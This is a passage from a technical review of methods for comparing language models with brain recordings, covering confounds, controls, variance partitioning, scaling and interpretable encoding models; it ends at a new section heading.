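With contiguous splits, GPT-2 XL explained 3.2% and 3.7% of the variance in the language regions in the two reading experiments. Feghhi and colleagues then tried two features that can be recorded without understanding the sentence, its number of words and its position in the passage (first through fourth). Together these explained 1.3% and 3.1%.

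Even before training, a language model's hidden states contain information about a sentence's length and position. Feghhi and colleagues explain how this happens in an untrained GPT-2 XL. Each layer includes a step that turns numbers averaging zero into numbers averaging slightly more than zero. When researchers sum the hidden states of all the words in a sentence, these small positive averages add up, so longer sentences get larger totals. GPT-2 also adds a vector to each word's embedding to mark its place in the input. Even when these vectors are random, they make the hidden states of sentences in the same position more similar.

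Length and position accounted for 98% and 100% of the variance that the untrained model explained. After correction for multiple tests, adding the untrained model to these two features did not significantly improve the prediction in any voxel. So on this dataset, the success of untrained models is not evidence that the transformer architecture is brain-like.

The trained model is a harder case. Feghhi and colleagues added features in order of complexity and calculated how much of GPT-2 XL's explained variance they could account for:

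| Features included | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus embeddings for word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus features for sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Only the first row is about signals unrelated to language. Length and position alone leave 61% and 39% of GPT-2 XL's explained variance unaccounted for. Word embeddings carry information about meaning, so the second row shows that the model's advantage owes little to its use of context, not that its score is spurious. Saying that "simple features" explain most of the score can obscure this difference.

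Feghhi and colleagues also caution that they did not analyse any dataset with many hours of recordings per person, such as the LeBel stories, and that the gap between simple and complex features may be much larger in such data. With only 384 and 243 sentences, a regression has little data for learning what a hidden state adds to a word embedding.

### Variance partitioning

The percentages in the table come from a form of variance partitioning, which measures how much two feature spaces explain separately and together. Researchers fit three regressions for each voxel: one with the nuisance features (those they want to rule out), one with the language model's features, and one with both. They then calculate

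unique to the language model = R²(both) − R²(nuisance)

unique to the nuisance features = R²(both) − R²(model)

shared = R²(model) + R²(nuisance) − R²(both)

Suppose the nuisance features explain 3% of a voxel's variance, the language model 4%, and the two together 5%. The language model then uniquely explains 2%, the nuisance features uniquely explain 1%, and either can explain the remaining 2%. Half of the language model's original score could have come from the nuisance features. The comparison has to use R² on test data, since correlations do not add up this way.

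The method can go wrong if the combined regression predicts worse than one of its parts. This often happens with small datasets, because each added feature makes it easier to fit noise. Feghhi and colleagues reduced the problem by using banded ridge regression, since an ordinary ridge penalty tends to give too little weight to a space with one or four features when it is fitted alongside one with 1,600. For each voxel, they also used whichever subset of the feature spaces predicted it best. This keeps a bad combined fit from hiding the language model's contribution, but they selected the subset on the test data, so all the resulting scores are somewhat too high.

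Variance partitioning cannot determine where the shared part comes from. In the third dataset that Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed, five people read eight-word sentences while electrodes recorded activity directly from the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG). A word's position in its sentence accounted for everything the untrained GPT-2 XL predicted and 82% of what the trained one predicted. But Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that this positional signal probably reflects people building up the meaning of the sentence. Treating position as a nuisance in that dataset could therefore remove the signal of the process that researchers want to study.

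The unique part is therefore a conservative estimate of the language model's contribution, provided the nuisance features are complete. If they capture the confound only roughly, the remainder is wrongly attributed to the language model. For instance, a word count will miss an effect that depends on the number of syllables.

### Features extracted in different ways

Hadidi, Feghhi, Song and colleagues extended this work to a wider range of models, methods and datasets in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025). They found that positional signals and word rate predicted brain responses about as well as trained language models did, and fully accounted for the predictions of untrained ones. They also found that the way researchers extract hidden states can favour one class of model over another when comparing models.

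*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) contains an example of such a mismatch. Parra compared models that use only the preceding words as context, such as GPT-2, with models that use context in both directions, such as BERT. Parra averaged the hidden states of all the words in the sentence for the first group, but used the hidden state of a single special token at the start for the second. The best left-to-right model scored 0.65 and the best bidirectional one 0.46, and Parra concluded that reading word by word makes a model more faithful to human language processing. The difference in scores could equally come from the averaging, since a mean keeps information about every word, while the special token may not.

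Researchers can check whether a ranking of models depends on how features were extracted by using the same extraction method for every model, then repeating the comparison with a second method. Feghhi and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-2 XL and found that summing features over the words of a sentence worked as well as, or better than, using the last word alone. The drawback of summing is that it made sentence length easy to read out of the untrained model.

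### A signal at the edges of the scan

Researchers found the confounds described so far because they suspected them and built features to test for them. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) found another by accident in the story-listening data. They had an AI coding agent write features directly in code, without training a network. A fixed program fitted the ridge regression and returned the score, and the agent then revised its features and tried again.

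The search used one participant, UTS03. The program fitted the regression on eight stories and averaged the correlation across 95,556 voxels on three other stories. For each word, the agent's features could use that word and the ten before it. GPT-2 XL, given the same text, had an average correlation of 0.079.

For more than 200 rounds, the agent's score rose slowly as it added features for the content of words. Then it jumped from 0.067 to 0.104 in one step. Because the features were readable code, Mehta and colleagues could see what had changed. The new features recorded only how far into the story each word came. Used alone, they scored about 0.090, which was better than GPT-2 XL.

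Mehta and colleagues then averaged the brain responses over all voxels and all 84 of the participant's scans. The average started high and ended low. Each of the first five images was above the scan's mean in at least 83 of the 84 scans, and each of the last five was below it in at least 83. The other two participants with extended recordings showed almost the same curve, with correlations of 0.98 or higher between people. Mehta and colleagues also fitted the position features on half the scans, and the resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average curve in the other half.

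Holding out whole stories does not help here. Every scan has the same shape, so a regression can learn the shape from the training stories and apply it to a story it has never encountered. Mehta and colleagues confirmed this on ten further stories that the agent had not used in its search, and then rescored the same predictions after cutting 30 images from each end of every scan:

| Features | Full scans | Edges removed |
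|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| Agent's features just before the jump | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Agent's features just after the jump | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| Agent's final features | 0.048 | 0.026 |

The agent's final features appear to do slightly better than GPT-2 XL on the full scans, but little more than half as well without the edges. The position features lowered the score in the middle of the scan, probably because the regression learned their weights mainly from the edges. All the scores are lower than in the original search, partly because participants heard these ten stories only once.

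Readable features made the discovery much easier, but reading them was not enough. The search log lists the first model after the jump under a name that includes "StoryArc", and someone who trusted that label might have announced that the brain tracks the arc of a narrative. The plot of the average response showed that the signal followed the scan. With unreadable features, a large jump in a single step would still have looked suspicious, but its cause would have been harder to find.

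Parts of this problem were already known. LeBel and colleagues had removed ten images from each end of every scan because the signal is unstable there. In 2023, Antonello and colleagues reported that some voxels' responses drift during the first minute. According to Mehta and colleagues, this drift could inflate the scores of long-context features by up to 20%. Antonello and colleagues corrected for it by leaving out the first 100 seconds of each test story, and others, including Binhuraib and colleagues, adopted the same rule.

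Long contexts can reveal how much time has passed since a story began. If a model receives all the preceding text up to a limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), its input keeps growing for the first two minutes or so, and its hidden states may reflect how much text has gone by. An eleven-word window fills within about four seconds and reveals almost nothing about elapsed time after that, which may be why removing the edges left GPT-2 XL's score unchanged. Researchers who compare short and long contexts could therefore mistake drift for a benefit of context.

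The correction by Antonello and colleagues removes 50 images from the start of the test story but leaves the end of the scan and the training data unchanged. Mehta and colleagues advise trimming both ends by roughly 40 images, or 80 seconds, in training as well as testing. They cut 30 in their own reruns, or 40 counting the ten already missing from the published data. After this trimming, a new search of 3,949 rounds improved gradually and showed no such jump.

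Trimming removes much of the data from short stories. The shortest scan in Mehta and colleagues' data has 157 images, and cutting 30 from each end removes 38% of it. They recommend trimming for studies that are sensitive to context length or story position. They consider the dataset exceptionally good and think others' conclusions from it stand, since essentially all of those studies used single words or short contexts. That is plausible given the GPT-2 XL result, but they tested it on only one model and one participant, and a study with longer contexts would need its own check.

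### Word length and speech sounds

Confounds can also come from the words themselves, as in Toneva's example of word length acting as a proxy for speech sounds. Neither contiguous splits nor trimming would remove this confound, because word length and speech sounds are correlated in every story and throughout each scan.

If a language model predicts responses well in a region that should respond to sound rather than meaning, the prediction may rely on simple features such as word length. Researchers can test for this by adding the number of letters and speech sounds per fMRI image to the nuisance features and calculating what the language model still explains. For recordings of people reading, the equivalent features would describe what is on the screen, since a longer word covers more of it. Researchers can also remove word length from the hidden states and measure how much prediction accuracy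 falls, which tests the language model itself as well as serving as a control.

Whether word length counts as a confound depends on the claim. It is a confound if the claim is that a model represents meaning as the brain does, but the number of sounds in a word may be the property of interest in a study of how the brain processes speech.

### Untrained and mismatched models

An untrained copy of a language model has random weights but the same layers, number of features and way of dividing text into tokens as the trained model. If it predicts fMRI responses as well as the trained model does, training on language did not contribute to the result. One untrained copy may do better than another by luck, so Feghhi and colleagues averaged over ten copies.

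Untrained models can be expected to score above zero, partly because of length and position and partly because a random embedding still gives "mother" the same numbers every time it occurs. A regression can therefore learn how a voxel responds to common words even when the language model is untrained. Comparing trained and untrained versions of a model is more useful, and the evidence suggests that training helps. Parra cites a 2022 study by Pasquiou and colleagues in which untrained models matched brain responses to some degree and training improved the scores across architectures. In the reanalysis by Feghhi and colleagues, the trained GPT-2 XL explained variance beyond what length and position explained, but the untrained version did not.

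Parra used models trained on protein sequences instead of text as a different control. These models learned to fill in missing amino acids, much as BERT learns to fill in missing words. On 243 sentences from the Pereira dataset, the three protein models scored 0.03 or less, while the worst text-trained model scored 0.23. Parra concludes that the match between models and brains is specific to human language.

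This result rules out one sceptical explanation, that any large transformer would do well whatever its training. It is weaker evidence about which properties of language matter. A model whose vocabulary is amino acids has no sensible way to represent English words, so it may fail only because it cannot tell them apart. Static word embeddings would pass the same test. Parra also used five apparently random 80/20 splits without stating whether sentences from the same passage stayed together. Nor did Parra compare the models with sentence length and position, although these explained so much in the same dataset.

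Parra's other main result is ambiguous in a similar way. Setting the models' position vectors to zero lowered their scores by as much as 0.4. Parra takes this to mean that sentence structure matters, but the change also removes a cue to sentence length. It also gives the models inputs unlike any they received in training, which could damage everything they compute.

Researchers can also keep the trained model and give it the wrong text. They pair the brain responses to one story with hidden states from another, refit the regression, and measure how well it still predicts the responses. If both stories start at the first image, the mismatched features keep their timing within the scan, so a score above chance reveals a confound from scan-edge signals. If researchers instead shift the test story's features by a minute or two, the information about position shifts with the words. The score will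 then fall even if it depended entirely on position, and the model will wrongly appear to pass the test.

### How much of the match survives

*How well do language models describe the brain?* (Fodor, 2025) reanalysed six fMRI datasets with 74 participants in total. The stimuli included written sentences, written stories and spoken narratives. To limit autocorrelation, Fodor divided the stories into sentences and estimated one response per sentence, as researchers do for isolated sentences. Both voxelwise regression and a comparison of similarity matrices gave significant positive correlations for every model on every dataset. Language models usually did better than static word embeddings, but the advantage was modest and varied between datasets.

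These findings are consistent with those of Feghhi and colleagues. In both studies, a real relationship remains under stricter methods, and word embeddings that ignore context account for much of it. However, Fodor's work is a conference poster, and its abstract gives no effect sizes. The abstract also mentions no control for sentence length or position, so the work is better evidence about autocorrelation than about the other confounds.

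*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a much more negative result. It requires a model to pass all four of its tests. The model must predict new brain data better than both nuisance features and a set of "severe" controls. Its pattern of relationships with different brain areas must resemble the pattern between brains. Removing one kind of information from its features must harm predictions of the matching brain responses more than predictions of other responses. Its score must also come close to the agreement between brain recordings. In all 146 final comparisons, the controls explained the result.

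The severe controls are useful for anyone designing an evaluation. They include random features with the same number of dimensions, random features with the same autocorrelation, features shifted in time, and features from text with shuffled words or reversed context. The real model improved on the nuisance features in 196 of 414 comparisons, but it did not beat the best severe control in any of those 196.

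That standard is hard to meet. Jia names eight severe controls and compares the real model with whichever scored highest. If the real model and all eight controls were equally good, the real model would come first only 11% of the time. Some of the controls also keep a lot of linguistic information. Shuffled text still contains the same words, so a model that predicts brain responses through word meanings could tie with its own control. Jia acknowledges that severe controls can absorb language-related variance.

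The data limit the conclusion further. The main recordings come from ECoG, other electrodes inside the brain, and magnetoencephalography, and none are fMRI. One magnetoencephalography dataset supplies 378 of the 414 predictive comparisons. The models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, which is small. Jia found a positive raw correlation between prediction and measurement in only 35 of the 414 comparisons, so the controls often had little apparent success to explain. Jia also ran the procedure on known signals to show that it can give a positive result, but only a simulated signal passed all four tests. The preprint makes a good case for stronger controls, but it is weak evidence that larger models fail to predict fMRI responses to stories.

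### A checklist for an evaluation

The order below matters, since the first two steps change the data that all the later ones use.

1. Keep every passage or story entirely in training or entirely in testing, including when choosing the layer and the ridge penalty. Run the blurred features of Feghhi and colleagues through the same pipeline, and look for a leak if they predict anything.

2. Average the responses over voxels and scans, aligned first to the start of the scan and then to the end. If the average drifts, trim both ends in the training and test data. Report the score with and without trimming, especially when comparing context lengths.

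3. List the nuisance features before looking at the test scores. For stories, these should include word rate, word length, speech sounds and position in the scan. For passages, add sentence length and position. Fit them with banded ridge regression and report R² for the nuisance features alone, the language model alone, and both together. If a feature might reflect real language processing, give the result with and without it.

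4. Run at least several untrained copies of the language model, with the same context, layer selection and method of combining words. When comparing different models, repeat the analysis with a second way of extracting their features.

5. Refit the regression with features from the wrong story, aligned to the start of the scan. Repeat this with several different pairings, because one mismatched story may resemble the right one by chance. Then compare the real score with the whole range of mismatched scores instead of only the highest.

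## What a correlation says about the language model

Even if a language model's brain score passes every check on that list, it does not show that the model computes what the brain computes. The score depends only on what the features contain, and very different computations can produce features with the same content.

### From prediction to mechanism

A clean correlation shows that the features contain information linearly related to the voxel's response. Many feature spaces would fail this test, as the features of Parra's protein models did, because they contained almost no such information.

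The regression may use only a small part of the model. Suppose a hidden state has 1,000 uncorrelated numbers of equal variance, and the repeatable part of a voxel's response follows only one of them. With enough data, ridge regression puts nearly all the weight on that number, and the prediction reaches the noise ceiling whatever the other 999 represent. A brain score therefore measures how much of the voxel's response the model accounts for. Researchers would have to predict the model's features from the brain responses to find out how much of the model has a counterpart in the brain.

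Different models can also predict equally well. Let H be a table of hidden states with one row per brain image, and w the weights that predict a voxel. Now take a second model whose features are mixtures of the first model's, H′ = HA, where A is any invertible matrix. With the weights A⁻¹w, the second model predicts

H′(A⁻¹w) = HAA⁻¹w = Hw

which is the same response for every image. A ridge penalty breaks the exact tie, because the mixed features may need larger weights, but that has little to do with resemblance to the brain. So if each feature in one model stands for a property that people recognise, and another model blends those properties beyond recognition, their scores may be almost identical.

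The score doesn't depend on how the hidden states were produced, either. A spreadsheet listing GPT-2's hidden states for the training and test stories would score the same as GPT-2, even though a spreadsheet doesn't process language.

In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth describe the underlying logical error. If the brain encodes some property, a model that also encodes it should predict the brain better than one that does not, other things being equal. Researchers reverse this reasoning when they conclude that the brain has a property because the best-predicting models share it. Those models share many properties, and the correlation doesn't show which of them matter. Guest and Martin (2023) discuss the limits of such inferences. Cheng and Antonello (2024) cite them in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* when cautioning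 that similarity to a model is weak grounds for conclusions about mechanisms in the brain.

Han, Poggio and Cheung asked in 2023 whether such scores would identify the right vision model if researchers already had it. In a control test that bears on this question for language, Jia used one brain recording as the "model" of another and checked whether its pattern of relationships with different brain areas matched better than a shuffled pattern. The real pattern passed on all nine summary measures for repeated recordings in one dataset, but on none of them for different people listening to the same podcast. Since even human brains failed this test as models of each other, a language model's failure is poor evidence that it works differently from a brain. However, the result may not apply to fMRI scores, because the recordings came from electrodes inside the brain and Jia compared patterns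 across areas instead of predicting single voxels.

Even if a language model's hidden states predicted fMRI responses perfectly, the correlation would not explain the model or the brain, because researchers don't know in advance what the numbers in a hidden state mean or what the neurons in a voxel compute. To explain the voxel, they would have to identify the information it shares with the hidden state. Explaining the model would also require showing how it produces that information and whether it uses it.

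### The dispute over next-word prediction

The best-known attempt to infer a mechanism from brain scores concerns predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive next and uses its errors to revise later predictions. The 2021 comparison by Schrimpf and colleagues seemed to support the theory, because models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores.

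Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, extended the idea using fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to short stories. They proposed that the brain predicts at several levels and over several timescales, whereas language models learn to predict only nearby words. To test this, they added longer-range predictions to a model's features. In an earlier version of this work, adding information about future words improved predictions of brain responses.

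Antonello and Huth propose instead that learning to predict words is one of many ways to discover generally useful features of language. They compared 97 feature spaces using recordings of five people who each listened to about five hours of stories. The features came from word embeddings, language models, translation models and models that label words by properties such as part of speech. Feature spaces that better predicted the next word also tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.85), which replicated the earlier result.

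They then measured how useful each feature space was for reconstructing the others. For each space, they trained a small linear network to compress ordinary word embeddings into 20 numbers, keeping only the information needed to reproduce that space. They tested how well those 20 numbers predicted every other space, and scored each space by how often it outperformed the others. This measure of generality had a correlation of 0.86 with brain scores, which was not significantly different from the correlation for next-word prediction.

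A third comparison shows how little such correlations prove. Antonello and Huth measured how well each feature space predicted the internal features of a model that translates English into German. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with brain scores. The reasoning used for next-word prediction would imply that listeners process English stories by translating them into German, but none of the participants spoke German fluently. A common cause is more plausible, since features that capture many aspects of language will help with all these tasks.

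The generality explanation is also based on a correlation, and Antonello and Huth acknowledge that they have not proved it. Their 97 feature spaces came from only 14 sources, with many taken from the same model, so they provide far fewer than 97 independent cases.

Comparing layers within one model avoids some of these problems, because the layers share the same training text and objective. In two sizes of GPT-2, next-word prediction improved almost continuously towards the last layer, but brain scores peaked 60% to 80% of the way through the model and then fell sharply. Antonello and Huth used variance partitioning to check whether the last layer still explained additional variance in a few parts of the cortex. In GPT-2 small, the last layer, the twelfth, explained no significant variance beyond the ninth in any part of the cortex, while the ninth explained some that the twelfth did not.

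This fits poorly with the claim that brain responses resemble a model's next-word predictions, but it does not rule out prediction in the brain. The model computes its prediction from the ninth layer's output, so that layer may already contain much of the relevant information. People might also predict ideas instead of particular words. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but ask its supporters to say what result would count against it. fMRI also cannot easily distinguish a prediction made just before a word from the response to the word itself. Antonello and Huth conclude that brain scores do not support predictive coding, but say their results are not evidence against it.

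Recordings with better time resolution seemed to offer more direct evidence. In 2022, Goldstein and colleagues used electrodes on the brain to show that activity before a word begins carries information about that word's embedding. This could mean that listeners had predicted the word. But words in a story are also correlated with the words before them. After "once upon a", the next word is almost certainly "time", so a regression can learn to associate the embedding of "time" with the brain's response to "once upon a". The regression would then appear to detect "time" before the speaker says it, even if the listener predicts nothing.

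*Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses work supporting this alternative, in which Schönmann and colleagues conclude that dependencies between words in the stories can explain the apparent encoding of upcoming words. Goldstein and colleagues removed simple relationships between neighbouring words, but this may not be enough, because words also depend on one another over longer distances.

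### Holding next-word prediction constant

Merlin and Toneva tried to separate next-word prediction from other information by altering the model and its input, using three small GPT-2 models and the *Harry Potter* recordings. In one alteration, they scrambled the words within each 20-word window. The model still received the same words, so they assumed that its information about individual words was unchanged, while information from word order was lost. In the other, which they call stimulus-tuning, they trained the model further on parts of the chapter and tested it on a held-out part.

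Stimulus-tuning improved both next-word prediction and brain scores, although one comparison suggests that a model can predict better and still have a lower brain score. On scrambled text, the tuned model predicted the next word better than the original model did on normal text, but its brain score was lower. The tuning may have taught the model which names and words were likely in this book, which would help it guess words even when they were out of order.

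The main test compares two drops in brain score. For each model, let Δ be the score with normal text minus the score with scrambled text. Merlin and Toneva chose a stage of the further training at which scrambling harmed the next-word predictions of both models by about the same amount. If brain scores depend linearly on next-word prediction, that part of the drop cancels when they calculate

residual = Δ(tuned) − Δ(original)

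Suppose scrambling lowers the original model's brain score from 0.10 to 0.08 and the tuned model's from 0.12 to 0.07. The drops are 0.02 and 0.05, so the residual is 0.03. Neither individual words nor next-word prediction should account for it. Merlin and Toneva suggest it reflects information carried by several words together, such as who did what to whom.

They found a positive average residual across the three models in two language regions, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. This evidence is suggestive but weak. Participants varied so much that statistical significance was hard to reach, and the residual was smaller in larger models, possibly because the chapter was too short to teach them much. The cancellation also depends on a linear relationship between next-word prediction and brain score, and their correlation was only 0.61. Scrambled text may also make a model represent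 individual words less well, in which case the residual would not isolate the effect of word order.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies, describes a simpler dissociation found by Aw and Toneva. Training models to summarise stories improved their brain scores but not their next-word predictions. Together with the results from scrambled text, this makes it unlikely that brain scores reflect only skill at next-word prediction.

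### Why middle layers predict best

Cheng and Antonello propose that intrinsic dimensionality could explain the middle layers' high scores. A layer's intrinsic dimensionality is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the hidden states it produces. A coiled string takes up three dimensions of space, but one number is enough to locate any point along it, so its intrinsic dimensionality is one. Similarly, a layer with thousands of features may produce hidden states that can be described with far fewer coordinates.

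They estimated this for each layer by giving the model 10,000 snippets of 20 words and analysing the distances between the resulting hidden states. They measured how well each layer predicted fMRI responses in three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of stories. They also fitted a small additional map from each layer to the vocabulary to see how well the model could already predict the next word at that layer.

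In all four models, which ranged from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, layers with higher intrinsic dimensionality predicted brain responses better. The average correlation across layers was between 0.85 and 0.96. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of models from Meta, brain scores peaked at layer 17, where next-word prediction also began to improve sharply. Cheng and Antonello interpret this as two phases, in which the model first combines words into increasingly abstract features and then narrows these down to a choice of next word. They argue that the first phase accounts for the match with the brain.

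They checked whether the peaks were just a product of a layer's position by following Pythia 6.9B, whose training checkpoints are public, through nine stages of training. The peak in dimensionality moved during training and ended at layer 13, where brain scores also peaked. Across all layers and stages, the two measures correlated at 0.94. The shared peak is better evidence than this correlation, because both measures generally rise with training and would correlate for that reason alone.

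These results count against the idea that brain scores are high because a layer's output resembles a next-word prediction. They are less conclusive about abstraction, again because a correlation with brain scores doesn't establish a cause. Features that vary in more ways also give a regression more variation to fit with, so they might predict many things better, whether or not the brain builds up meaning in the same way.

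### Larger models

Larger language models predict words better, so their higher brain scores seemed to support a deeper similarity to the brain. The main early study is *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023), by Antonello, Vaidya and Huth. As López-Cardona and colleagues summarise it, brain scores rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same amount. Scores also rose with the amount of training data and with performance on language tasks, but longer hidden states without better performance could lower them.

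*Scale matters*, a study using electrodes on the brain, found the same logarithmic pattern in models from 82 million to 70 billion parameters. The paper describes a plateau among the largest models, though one reviewer saw a possible decline after 13 billion. It also found that larger models reached their best features after about the same number of layers as smaller ones, so a larger proportion of their layers came after the peak. This fits the two-phase account.

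These trends are hard to interpret because larger models usually have longer hidden states, which give the regression more features to combine. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study by Lin, Zhu and Schuler that controlled for this by measuring how much each trained model could explain beyond an untrained copy. With this control, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that model size did not reliably predict brain scores after controlling for the number of features.

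Surprisal avoids the problem because every model gives one number per word. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) tested 17 models from three families. They first used recordings of 78 people listening to stories, averaged the signal within each language region, and included word length and position in the regression. Surprisal from larger models fitted new data significantly worse. They found the same trend for the Pereira sentences, but it was no longer significant when they averaged the responses across participants.

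Their explanation is that large models have become better than people at predicting rare words. Consider three words to which small and large models assign these probabilities, with surprisal in bits (logarithms to base 2):

| Word | Small model | Large model | Listener's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to predict | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1 |
| Harder to predict | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) | 3 |
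| Rare | 1/1000 (10 bits) | 1/10 (3.3 bits) | 9 |

The small model's surprisal correlates almost perfectly with the listener's response. The large model's correlation is only 0.78 because its surprisal for the rare word is low. Regression can multiply all the surprisals by a constant, but it cannot raise the value for the rare word alone.

A regression on hidden states can use thousands of features. A large model's hidden states may still contain information about how rare a word is, what it means and how it fits the sentence. The regression can give weight to that information and largely ignore whatever makes the model unusually good at guessing the word. So as models grow, their hidden states can predict brain responses better while their surprisal predicts them worse. Brain scores from hidden states show that a regression can extract the useful information from a model, but the model may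 still behave quite unlike a person.

The surprisal results undermine the assumption that better next-word prediction always makes a model more brain-like. They are still compatible with the idea that people predict words, because if listeners predict imperfectly, an equally imperfect model should match them best.

### Changes during training

AlKhamissi and colleagues followed eight sizes of Pythia through 34 stages of training, up to about 300 billion tokens. For the first 128 million tokens, brain scores stayed close to those of the untrained models. They then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and levelled off. The models continued to gain world knowledge and reasoning skill after the peak, during the remaining 97% or more of training.

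AlKhamissi and colleagues found that brain scores rose during training along with scores on tests of formal competence, or knowledge of the rules of language. Brain scores were less closely related to functional competence, which includes world knowledge and reasoning. Better next-word prediction was associated with higher brain scores only up to about 2 billion training tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the brain's language network mainly encodes linguistic form. The timing fits that conclusion, but many things improve early in training, and the correlation does not establish which of them drives the brain score.

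Other evidence suggests that models learn the relevant features early. López-Cardona and colleagues describe work by Hosseini and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, came close to the highest brain scores. This need not conflict with the flat start in Pythia, because a model can read the same text many times and so may have processed more than 100 million words in training.

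AlKhamissi and colleagues found that scores at the plateau remained below the limit set by agreement between people, so the models have not explained everything that could be explained. Further training on next-word prediction does not seem to close that gap.

### The case for convergence

The strongest argument for taking brain scores seriously is that so many different models score well. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed an explanation, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their internal features converge on a shared statistical description of the world. The more tasks and data a model must handle, the fewer sets of features will work, so models that start out different end up alike. If the brain must handle similar tasks and data, it might arrive at similar features.

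López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023 and concluded that the evidence generally supports this idea. Models trained on both text and images usually predict brain responses better than models trained on one alone, and middle layers predict them better than final layers across many study designs. In one study, models trained on different languages had features that were similar apart from a rotation, and could predict responses in speakers of other languages with little loss of accuracy. This conclusion is more encouraging than that of Karamolegkou and colleagues, who found the evidence from more than 30 earlier studies ambiguous.

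The support is uneven, though. One study in the review found that training models to follow instructions raised brain scores by an average of 6%, while another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. The review counts the evidence on model size as favourable overall, despite the contrary result from Lin, Zhu and Schuler. It treats the trends as qualitative because the studies differ so much in their data and methods. 22 of the 25 studies used encoding models, so a weakness of that method could affect nearly all of them.

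Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) provide more specific evidence in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*. They analysed fMRI recordings of 17 people who encountered 180 concepts in sentences, pictures and clouds of related words. For each voxel, they measured how consistently it responded to the same concept across the three formats. A voxel that responded strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in every format would score highly.

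All 15 models in the study better predicted responses in voxels that responded more consistently, even in areas that respond little to language. This suggests that the models' features carry information about concepts as well as the form of sentences. But each picture and word cloud included the concept's name, so a voxel could respond consistently because the same printed word appeared each time. This is a particular concern in the visual areas, one of the study's three regions of interest. A version with unlabelled pictures would be a better test.

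Even strong evidence of convergence would not show that a particular model works like the brain. If many models learn similar features, they should all predict the brain about equally well, even if they compute those features differently. The score would then give researchers little reason to prefer one of these models as an account of the brain. They could choose the one whose features they can interpret, provided it predicts about as well as the others.

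## Readable models tested on voxel prediction

To find out how much accuracy they give up by using a readable model, researchers fit a readable feature space and a language model's hidden states to the same recordings and compare the scores. Claims for readable language models such as the generalized induction head rest on such comparisons. The result depends on which black-box model the researchers choose, because a readable model that matches BERT, which Google released in 2018, may still predict much less accurately than a newer language model.

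### Eng1000, the usual baseline

Researchers who propose a new readable feature space usually compare it with Eng1000, which has 985 co-occurrence features. Each feature has a name, so a person can look up a voxel's weight for, say, co-occurrence with "house". A researcher can also multiply any word's 985 feature values by the voxel's weights and add the results. The model predicts that the voxel will respond most to the words with the highest totals.

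The feature names are less informative than they look, because a word that often occurs near "hospital" may concern illness, a building or a profession. Eng1000 also gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. A new model can predict better than it by using context, by describing single words better, or both, and the gain alone does not show which.

### One coefficient per phrase

Singh and colleagues added some context by using short phrases as well as words. Their model, Aug-GAM, is a generalized additive model, so its prediction is a sum of separate contributions. There is too little data to fit a separate weight for every phrase. The training stories contain 46,834 different three-word phrases, 71% of which occur only once, and a new story would contain many phrases that are not in the training stories.

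Aug-GAM gets around this by using BERT while fitting. Singh and colleagues pass each phrase p through BERT separately to get a list of numbers φ(p), and add up the lists for all the phrases in the text. They then fit one set of weights w for each voxel:

prediction = b + w·[φ(p₁) + φ(p₂) + …] = b + w·φ(p₁) + w·φ(p₂) + …

Because BERT processes each phrase in isolation, w·φ(p) is a single number that is the same wherever the phrase occurs. The researchers can compute it once and store it in a dictionary. Suppose the entries for a voxel are 0.4 for "are you sure", 0.1 for "you sure about" and 0.2 for "sure about that". If b is zero and the model uses only three-word phrases, its prediction for "are you sure about that" is the sum of these entries, 0.7, which anyone can check by hand. The researchers need BERT again only for phrases missing from the dictionary.

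Aug-GAM's best result among 95,556 voxels was a test correlation of 0.76. In that voxel, the phrases with the largest coefficients expressed questioning or disbelief, such as "are you sure" and "wow I never". A person can look up any phrase's coefficient in the model's dictionary but can't take in tens of thousands of them, so in practice they read the top few phrases and name what they have in common. That name is an explanation the person adds, even though the dictionary itself is transparent.

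For film reviews, Singh and colleagues checked the coefficients against people's ratings of how positive each phrase was. The rank correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.39 for a conventional model with a separate weight for each phrase. Coefficients for voxels can't be checked this way because no comparable ratings exist.

Aug-GAM predicted voxel responses better than BERT did, both over all voxels and in the best-predicted ones. It also beat the linear baselines, which included Eng1000. Being readable therefore did not make its predictions worse in this test, which covered only one participant and one story. But on four text-classification tasks, a version of BERT trained for the task was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than Aug-GAM.

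The difference may arise because a brain image mixes responses to many words, which makes it harder for a model to benefit from exactly how those words combine. Combinations still matter in some voxels. Singh and colleagues found two voxels that a decision tree predicted better than Aug-GAM. Both seemed to respond when "says" occurred with "me" or "you", which an additive model can't capture if the words are far apart.

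### Features made from yes-or-no questions

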